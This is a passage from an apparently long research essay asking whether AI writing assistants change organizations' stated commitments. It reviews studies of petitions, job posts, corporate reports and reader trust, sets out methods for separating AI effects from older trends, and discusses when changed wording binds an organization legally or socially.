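Petitions became 49% longer at the median, so the problem could affect the Change.org result. It's hard to tell how much, because Corpus and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding system that wasn't among the three Liu and Shu tested. Two checks would show the size of the effect: replacing each petition with an older one of the same length, or comparing only petitions of similar length, as Liu and Shu did to correct their own results. They warn against another common correction, subtracting the average embedding from each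 text's embedding and rescaling, because it can reverse a real effect.

The fault can also hide convergence. If companies' risk sections become shorter with AI, a measure that rates longer texts as more similar could make them look more varied than they are. Counts of particular verbs don't have this problem, so the shift from "stop" to "implement" on Change.org is not a product of the embeddings.

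### A randomized trial with job posts

In a field experiment on an online labour market, Wiles and Horton (2025, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*) randomly chose which employers would be offered an AI-written first draft of a job post. The offer cut the time employers spent writing by 44% and made them 19% more likely to post a job, but it also made their posts more generic and less informative. In MIT Sloan's example, a human post might ask for a programmer with at least four years' experience who knows Python and Julia, while the AI version would ask for something closer to an experienced go-getter.

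The number of people hired did not rise, because AI-written posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire. The lower rate doesn't show that vague wording put good candidates off, because many of the extra posts came from employers who had little intention of hiring. If the tool increased posts from 100 to 119, and the extra 19 led to no hires while the other 100 did as well as before, the hiring rate per post would fall by 16%.

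The same employers may explain some of the vagueness, since an employer who isn't sure about hiring probably has few requirements to list. Press releases could change in this way too. If AI makes releases easier to write, an organization may publish more of them when it has little to announce, and its average release will contain less information even if AI removes nothing from the important ones. This explanation is less plausible for Change.org, where the number of writers didn't change.

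### How much of the change is older than AI

Companies' sustainability reports became vaguer long before ChatGPT was released. Hajin Kim's *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* describes an analysis of more than 15,000 documents published by over 2,100 US companies between 1998 and 2023. As more companies started to report, the average report became less specific and contained fewer numbers in its text, especially after 2015. It also contained more promotional language, which the researchers call "fluff". Only documents from 2023, the last year of the data, could include much AI writing.

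Some of the decline came from companies reporting for the first time, whose reports were less detailed. But reports from companies that had been reporting since 2015 or earlier also became less specific and less quantitative. Kim argues that outsiders can easily see whether a company publishes a report or signs up to a reporting standard, so pressure to do those things works. Outsiders find it harder to agree on how specific a report should be, so companies have less reason to make their reports more specific.

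These companies may not have dropped any promises. The researchers scored sentences, and the reports became much longer. If a report grows from 100 sentences to 200 and its specific sentences increase from 40 to 60, the specific share falls from 40% to 30% even though the report contains more detail. Companies also used more tables, so some of the missing figures may have moved into them.

A trend like this can mislead a study that compares texts from before and after ChatGPT. Suppose the share of a sector's statements that are specific falls by one percentage point every year from 2015 to 2026. The average for 2023 to 2026 would be four points lower than the average for 2019 to 2022 even if AI had no effect. Other corporate documents were also changing before ChatGPT. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites research from 2017 which found that US annual reports were growing longer and more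 redundant.

Research on academic writing also gives reason for caution in attributing changes to AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. For each year, it measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of that year's papers. This share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020 and then rose, reaching 0.45% in 2025. AI tools could not have started the rise, because it began in 2021, three conferences before the first one whose authors could have used them. The share was back at 0.39% in 2026, when AI use should have been highest.

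The researchers also found some similarity that came only from boilerplate. The most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from a copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for that year but in only 6% of the papers from 2019. The standard "About us" paragraph at the end of a press release can have the same effect. If a charity adds one to its template, its releases will immediately become more alike, even if the rest of their content stays the same.

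Some of the positive tone in corporate language also predates AI drafting. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, co-written by Wei Jiang, describes how companies adapted to investors who use software to read their filings. In 2011, researchers published a list of words that count as negative in financial texts, which software could use to score a company's tone. Companies whose filings were mostly downloaded by machines then began to avoid those words. Cao, another co-author, says the effect was stronger among companies with more to gain from a positive score, such as those that needed outside finance.

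Companies' incentives may help to show whether deliberate wording or AI drafting has made their texts more positive. Companies that adjust their tone for machine readers do so most when they have a reason to look good, but *More Than Human* found that AI text was less common among managers with a reason to mislead. So if tone becomes more positive mainly where the incentives are strongest, deliberate wording is the more likely cause. A rise that has little to do with incentives would point towards AI drafting.

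AI might nevertheless make the older trends worse. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), researchers told a model to make companies' climate disclosures look greener while keeping them accurate and about the same length. The model sometimes replaced useful information with platitudes, and it invented figures for emissions cuts in some versions that were supposed to stay accurate. Such figures would raise a report's score on any measure that only counts numbers. But most staff presumably don't ask a model to greenwash. The Auckland students' statements are closer to ordinary use, although they described a fictional company.

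### Other causes since 2022

Politics and regulation can change what an organization says at the same time as it adopts AI. Deloitte and USC Marshall's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* reports that the risk sections of large US companies keep getting longer, amid unusual political activity, wars and new rules. A company that expects political attacks on its climate targets may stop mentioning them, and one that fears being sued may replace "will" with "aim to". Such deliberate changes would lower a count of specific promises just as drift would. Regulation can also make texts more specific, by requiring figures that a company would have preferred to leave out.

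A popular new subject can also make the tone of organizations' texts more positive. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate responses to generative AI*, found that managers talked much more about generative AI on earnings calls after ChatGPT's release, and mostly in positive terms. Mirova's *Corporate Responses to Generative AI* reports that the share of calls in the study that mentioned it rose from 0.34% in the third quarter of 2022 to 9.25% soon afterwards. Because fewer than one call in ten mentioned generative AI, the subject could explain only a little of any early change in tone, though it has presumably become more common since.

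AI can affect what companies publish even when they write every word themselves. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* found that companies voluntarily disclosed less after ChatGPT's release if their disclosures were read more often by AI systems. The researchers had predicted this because investors who get their information through an unreliable AI system can't tell whether the company or the AI left something out. If this is why companies disclose less, AI is part of the cause, but rules about drafting with AI would not prevent it.

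Staff turnover is harder to separate from AI use. A charity's new head of communications may introduce an AI assistant and also prefer a more cautious style, and someone comparing the charity's releases before and after would attribute the effects of both to the assistant. In the US Congress, AI use seems to have spread largely as staff moved between offices. Researchers could separate the two effects by following individual writers, as Corpus and colleagues did with people who wrote several petitions. But organizations rarely name the author of a press release, so researchers would need access to internal records.

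Organizations also imitate one another. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that Barron's searched documents from large US companies for sentences of the form "it's not X, it's Y", which many people associate with AI. Barron's found 49 documents containing one in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. The Decoder puts the 2022 figure at about 46. Two quoted companies said their communications teams use AI, but another, Schwab, said its sentence was "100% human-generated". Staff who read each other's shareholder letters could easily spread a phrase that AI had made fashionable.

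The timing suggests that AI played a part, but also that ChatGPT's release is an imperfect dividing line. The phrase hardly became more common in 2023, and in the congressional press releases that Czuma studied, em dashes rose sharply only in 2025. A study that treats everything since November 2022 as the AI period includes at least a year in which many organizations had barely started using AI, so it may underestimate AI's effect. It would be better to use the date when each organization adopted AI.

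### Comparing early and late adopters

No published study appears to follow organizations' stated values from before they adopted AI to afterwards. The closest is a comparison in SF Magazine, in which ChatGPT wrote new mission statements for 22 of the largest US companies and 200 professionals answered a survey about the new and original versions. This shows what AI would write for these companies, but not whether any company's own statement changed after its staff began using AI.

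A study of adoption could use the same method as the Change.org research. Suppose that researchers collect press releases from charities that adopted AI drafting early and from others that adopted it late. They count the releases that contain a specific promise, such as keeping thirty beds open until March, before the early group adopted AI and again a few years later, when the late group was still officially working without it. (All the figures are invented.)

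| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 40% | 28% | −12 points |
| Late adopters | 41% | 35% | −6 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −6 points |

The share of releases with specific promises fell by 12 percentage points among early adopters of AI and by six points among late adopters, who were not yet officially using it. Half of the early adopters' fall therefore probably has other causes, such as a new law or the general trend towards vaguer language, and AI might explain the other six points.

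The calculation assumes that the early adopters would also have lost six points without AI. This is doubtful, because organizations choose when to adopt. Chatterji and colleagues found that the US public companies using ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than others, and spent more on research and administration. Larger organizations may have been growing more cautious anyway. Ali and colleagues found that mission-driven organizations limited or rejected AI where it conflicted with their mission, so the late group may contain the charities that care most about keeping their promises. Both kinds of selection would make AI look more harmful than it is.

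Researchers can partly check this by looking at the years before AI arrived. If the early adopters were already losing two more points a year than the late adopters, and the study covers three years, the older trend would account for all six points. If the two groups had moved together for years, the estimate would be more believable, though something else could still have happened to the early adopters when they adopted AI.

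The calculation also assumes that the late adopters weren't using AI. Staff often use it informally, which would make the estimate too low. If AI helped to write 60% of the early adopters' later releases and 20% of the late adopters', the gap in AI use would be 40 percentage points. If that gap produced the six-point difference between the groups, using AI for every release would produce a fall of 15 points (6 / 0.4). AI would then account for nine of the early adopters' 12 points and three of the late adopters' six, and other causes would account for three points in each group. The estimate would also be too low if late adopters copied the early adopters' phrases, because AI would then be indirectly reducing the number of promises in the late adopters' releases.

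The mix of releases also has to stay the same. If the early adopters published 100 releases before AI, 40 of them containing a promise, and later published the same 40 plus 43 more routine announcements, the share containing a promise would fall from 40% to 28% even though the charities had dropped no promises. Counting promises per year as well as per release would reveal this.

Even if all these assumptions held, a difference of six points could be due to chance. With 300 releases in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. With 1,000 in each, it would be just under six, so a six-point difference could barely be distinguished from zero. The real margin would be wider than these figures, because releases from the same charity tend to be similar and so provide less information than the same number from different charities.

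## When changed wording becomes a changed commitment

Changed wording becomes a changed commitment when people start to act on the new version. Research on organizations suggests that they often don't, especially with general statements of values. Specific public promises are harder to ignore, because donors, staff, customers and sometimes courts can compare them with what the organization does. No published study appears to have traced an AI edit through to a change in an organization's conduct.

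### Why official words may bind little

Meyer and Rowan (1977) give the classic account of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argue that schools, hospitals and public agencies survive partly by looking the way society expects. The policies this requires often get in the way of the work or conflict with one another, so organizations keep the official structure, let staff work around it, and avoid inspections that would reveal the gap.

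One way to do this is to make goals "ambiguous or vacuous". In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and public services avoid data about their effectiveness. This helps an organization win support from many groups, because nobody can easily show that it has failed. But staff may still care about the work, and they commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". The Northgate charity's night staff might open thirty beds every evening because people need them, even if they have never read the charity's press releases.

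Meyer and Rowan expect an organization's structure to match its work more closely when outsiders can easily evaluate the results. Beds are easy to count, so an edit that removes the number of beds from a charity's statement can decouple the statement from what the charity does, even if the charity isn't trying to hide anything.

Organizations also pick up official language from one another. DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (2000; first published 1983) gives three reasons why organizations in the same field become alike: pressure from governments and others they depend on, shared professional training, and imitation when they are unsure what to do. A phrase that a charity adopted for any of these reasons reveals little about its plans. An AI assistant could add to the imitation by offering a press officer the sector's usual phrase, even if the officer has never read another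 charity's releases.

A company's stated values are also a poor guide to what it is like to work there. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* reports that more than 80% of nearly 700 large companies published official values. The researchers compared the values of 562 companies with over a million reviews on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. According to NOBL's *Why Organizations Don’t Live up to Their Values*, the researchers found no correlation between how much a company emphasized a value and how well employees thought the company lived up to it. For four of the nine values, including collaboration and diversity, the correlation was weak and negative.

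This doesn't show that value statements have no effect. Suppose employees rate a company 2.5 out of 5 for collaboration. It adds collaboration to its official values and improves to 3, while companies that already score 3.5 see no need to mention it. The statement may have helped, but a comparison at that point would show that companies emphasizing collaboration scored lower on it. The study also covered only broad values, not specific promises.

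### What companies say about AI and the climate

Two recent studies of company reports show how hard it is to tell empty talk from real commitment. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) examined what companies said about AI in 33,064 filings from 2017 to 2025, but not whether AI had written the filings. The companies had all belonged to the S&P 500 index of large US firms. A passage counted as a report of actual use only if it said that the company was already using an AI technology for some purpose. Karasan used a language model to classify the passages, then corrected the totals with 1,000 passages that a person had classified, because the model had missed almost half of the reports of use.

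| Measure | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages about AI per 100 filings | 29 | 185 |
| Passages reporting actual use per 100 filings | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Share of AI passages reporting actual use | 26% | 13% |

Talk of AI grew about sixfold, while reports of use grew about threefold. Karasan calls this dilution rather than displacement, in which reports of use would have become rarer. Most of the added passages were general or unclear, and the share describing plans hardly changed.

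In 2023, passages about AI rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while reports of use stayed at about nine. Reports of use then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Talking about AI may have come before wider use of it, and perhaps partly led to it. But Karasan didn't test this, and AI use would probably have spread anyway as the technology improved. The study also didn't check whether companies were using AI as they reported.

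In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) studied the climate disclosures in one report from each of 828 US-listed companies. They used language models to classify the paragraphs about climate, and counted a company as committed if more than 40% of those paragraphs expressed a commitment. By this measure, 86.5% were committed. However, 12.7% of the committed companies had no quantitative target for emissions, while more than half of the uncommitted ones (59 of 112) had one. Hassani and colleagues see these mismatches, and the similarity of the reports, as signs of symbolic talk and imitation.

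The 40% threshold may explain some of the mismatches. A company with commitments in 39 of its 100 climate paragraphs would count as uncommitted, even if one of them set a firm target. The evidence for imitation is also indirect. The method reduces each report to four labels with 64 possible combinations, so many of the 828 reports were bound to share a combination. Companies that answer to the same regulators would probably write alike even if they never read each other's reports. A test of imitation would need to show which companies used a phrase first and which adopted it later.

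Companies with higher emissions were more likely to make commitments. This could be a way to protect their reputations, but they also have more emissions to cut. A single year of reports can't show whether they went on to cut them.

### How organizations talk themselves into commitments

The case that words do bind starts from the idea that saying something can itself be an action. Making a promise, for example, creates a new obligation. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) applies this idea to organizations, focusing on aspirational talk, in which an organization describes itself in a way it can't yet live up to. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an earlier paper on corporate social responsibility, argues that such gaps between words and conduct can lead to improvement.

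Once a company has published an aspiration, campaigners, journalists and its own employees can point out where it falls short, and the company may find it easier to change its conduct than to keep defending it. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied this process in the Equator Principles, an environmental and social standard for banks that finance large projects. The campaign group BankTrack attacked banks for financing tar sands and coal power "while claiming to adhere to the gold standard". BankTrack could cite the standard against the banks, but its complaint also suggests that their conduct was slow to change.

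Christensen and colleagues expect words to bind an organization most when they are published, come from someone with authority, and face a critical audience. A press release usually meets the first two conditions, even if AI supplied a sentence that nobody in charge thought about, because readers see only the organization's name. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020) argue that almost any text, official or not, can now lead to accusations of hypocrisy, so the risk isn't limited to formal statements of values.

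Drift can create commitments as well as remove them, because audiences may hear a promise even in vague language. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" inspired parodies and, according to Christensen and colleagues, increased the pressure on the company to phase out fossil fuels. In the AI version of the Northgate statement, the charity remains "committed to working with partners". If the charity later refused to discuss the closure with the council, the council could quote that sentence.

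Staff and partners may act on published words too. According to Emerald Publishing's summary of Lisa Koep's interviews, corporate responsibility professionals in the UK, Ireland and the US reported that public statements triggered action inside their organizations. One executive called them a "commitment device". People who produce such statements for a living may overestimate their effect. But a hospital that had read about the thirty beds, for example, might start sending homeless patients to the shelter, which would make it harder for the charity to close those beds.

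Aspirational talk can also lose its effect. Christensen and colleagues warn of "aspirational inflation", in which people hear so many ambitious claims that they stop expecting any of them to matter. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that employees may disengage if managers keep making claims that contradict the organization's practices. AI could speed this up by making such claims easier to write. Both papers are mainly theoretical, and the best-known cases involve organizations that already had critics. They show that an organization's words can bind it, but not how often ordinary press releases have that effect.

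### When the law holds an organization to its words

An aspiration is not a contract, as Christensen and colleagues point out, so an organization that falls short of one mainly loses trust and reputation. A precise promise can be legally binding. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), an English company advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. The Court of Appeal held that the advertisement was a binding offer. If it had promised "generous support for anyone affected", Mrs Carlill would probably have got nothing.

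An organization can also be liable for a statement that nobody there chose to make. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal did not expect customers to check one page against another. The case concerned a chatbot and a small sum, and it doesn't bind other courts. Still, a company that publishes a false claim to customers is unlikely to be less liable because a writing assistant added it.

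The Northgate charity probably wouldn't owe the council anything for breaking its promise, since the council gave nothing in return. But in England, a charity that raises money from donors for a specific purpose must generally spend it on that purpose. If the charity used its original statement to ask for donations to keep the thirty beds open, the money would have to go towards the beds. If it used the AI version, it could probably spend the money on almost anything that helped people find "a safe place to sleep", so the edit would have changed the charity's legal obligations as well as the statement's tone.

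### Whether readers rely on AI-assisted text

The loose-talk view assumes that readers discount smooth official language. In two experiments in June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested how people respond to AI-assisted text by showing a total of 8,798 UK readers human-written and AI-assisted political paragraphs from the main study.

In one experiment, 802 readers played a trust game. They received 20p for each paragraph they read and decided how much to give its author. The researchers told them that the author would get three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave an average of 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the other experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph on each. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the author's side on a 100-point scale.

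The researchers deliberately chose pairs of paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer either very little or a great deal.

| Advantage of AI-assisted text | Impression changed little | Impression changed a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Money given to the author | 0.58p | 2.49p |
| Persuasion | no significant difference | 2.87 points |

Röttger and colleagues suggest that the effects come from the distortion itself. But their measure of distortion includes gains in clarity, so readers may have preferred a clear paragraph to a muddled one. An experiment could test this by comparing AI versions that are equally clear but differ in how accurately they convey the writer's opinion.

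Whatever the reason, readers didn't automatically distrust polished text. Donors often know a charity's record, which may weaken the effect. But if the result carries over to organizations, people could be more willing to rely on a polished statement that misrepresents a charity than on the blunt but accurate draft.

### How an unnoticed change could settle in

The softened Northgate statement could gradually become the charity's actual position:

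1. A manager approves the release without noticing that the promise has gone.
2. A press officer uses it as the starting point for next winter's release.
3. New staff learn the charity's position from these releases.
4. The council, funders and journalists quote the new wording, and the charity starts to defend it.

This sequence is a hypothesis. The evidence is strongest for the approval step, because people in experiments usually left AI drafts unedited, though no manager checked their work.

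Offices routinely reuse old releases, and much workplace AI use already starts from existing text. Penttilä's *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts* is a longitudinal study of how one organization's aspirations became intertwined with its strategy documents. Those aspirations weren't unnoticed AI edits, so the study supports only the general idea that wording can carry over from one text to the next.

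There is little direct evidence that new staff learn an organization's positions from its published texts. Experiments have shown that writing with a biased assistant can change the writer's opinions, but not that colleagues then learn those opinions from the resulting text. How much staff rely on texts also depends heavily on their job. A new night worker will see thirty beds on the first shift, while a new press officer may know only what is in the file.

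Critics quote organizations' words back to them, as BankTrack did with the banks. They can also stop drift by quoting the earlier wording. If a local journalist asks why this year's statement doesn't mention the thirty beds, the charity will have to find out what happened.

Whether the change settles in depends on how often someone puts the promise back. If the chance of this is r each time the charity writes a new release, the chance that the promise is still missing after n releases is

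(1 − r)ⁿ

The probability that the promise is still missing after five releases is 17% if r is 30%, and 77% if r is 5%. The chance of restoring it is likely to fall as staff who remember the promise leave. The formula also treats each release as a new chance to notice the omission, but people who have missed it once will probably miss it again, so it could last longer than calculated.

Even then, someone would have to decide to spend the money for the beds on something else. That decision would be easier without the promise, but a contract with a funder or a queue outside the door might still keep the beds open.

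### Telling drift from a deliberate change

A charity that deliberately drops a promise may publish the same sentence as one that lost it by accident. Outsiders rarely see how the wording was approved, but they can look for other signs of whether the change was intended.

| What to check | If the change was deliberate | If it was drift |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Minutes, a policy paper or an announcement explain it | Nothing mentions it |
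| Timing | Most texts change at about the same time | Old and new wording appear side by side, perhaps after staff start using a new tool |
| Money and services | Budgets or services change too | They carry on as before |
| Answers to a direct question | Spokespeople give a consistent reason | They seem surprised, disagree or restore the old wording |

Asking the charity directly is the easiest of these checks and probably the most useful. A journalist could ask, "Will you keep thirty beds open every night until the end of March, whatever the council decides?" A clear yes would restore the commitment, and a clear no would show that the charity had changed its position or was changing it now.

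None of these signs is conclusive, because organizations sometimes choose vague wording on purpose without announcing it. Christensen and colleagues describe how this strategic ambiguity lets managers keep their options open and later deny that they meant anything specific. A charity that expects to run out of money in February might make its wording vaguer while all thirty beds are still open. With no announcement and no change in services, this deliberate change would look like drift. An organization that regrets an unpopular decision could also blame it on the software.

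The best evidence would be the original draft, the request to the assistant, the AI version and the messages in which staff approved it. Freedom of information laws may give outsiders access to these records at public bodies, but companies and charities can usually keep them private.

Drift can also become a deliberate change. If the charity's director notices in January that the promise has disappeared and decides to leave it out, the charity owes its donors the same explanation it would owe if the board had voted to drop the promise.
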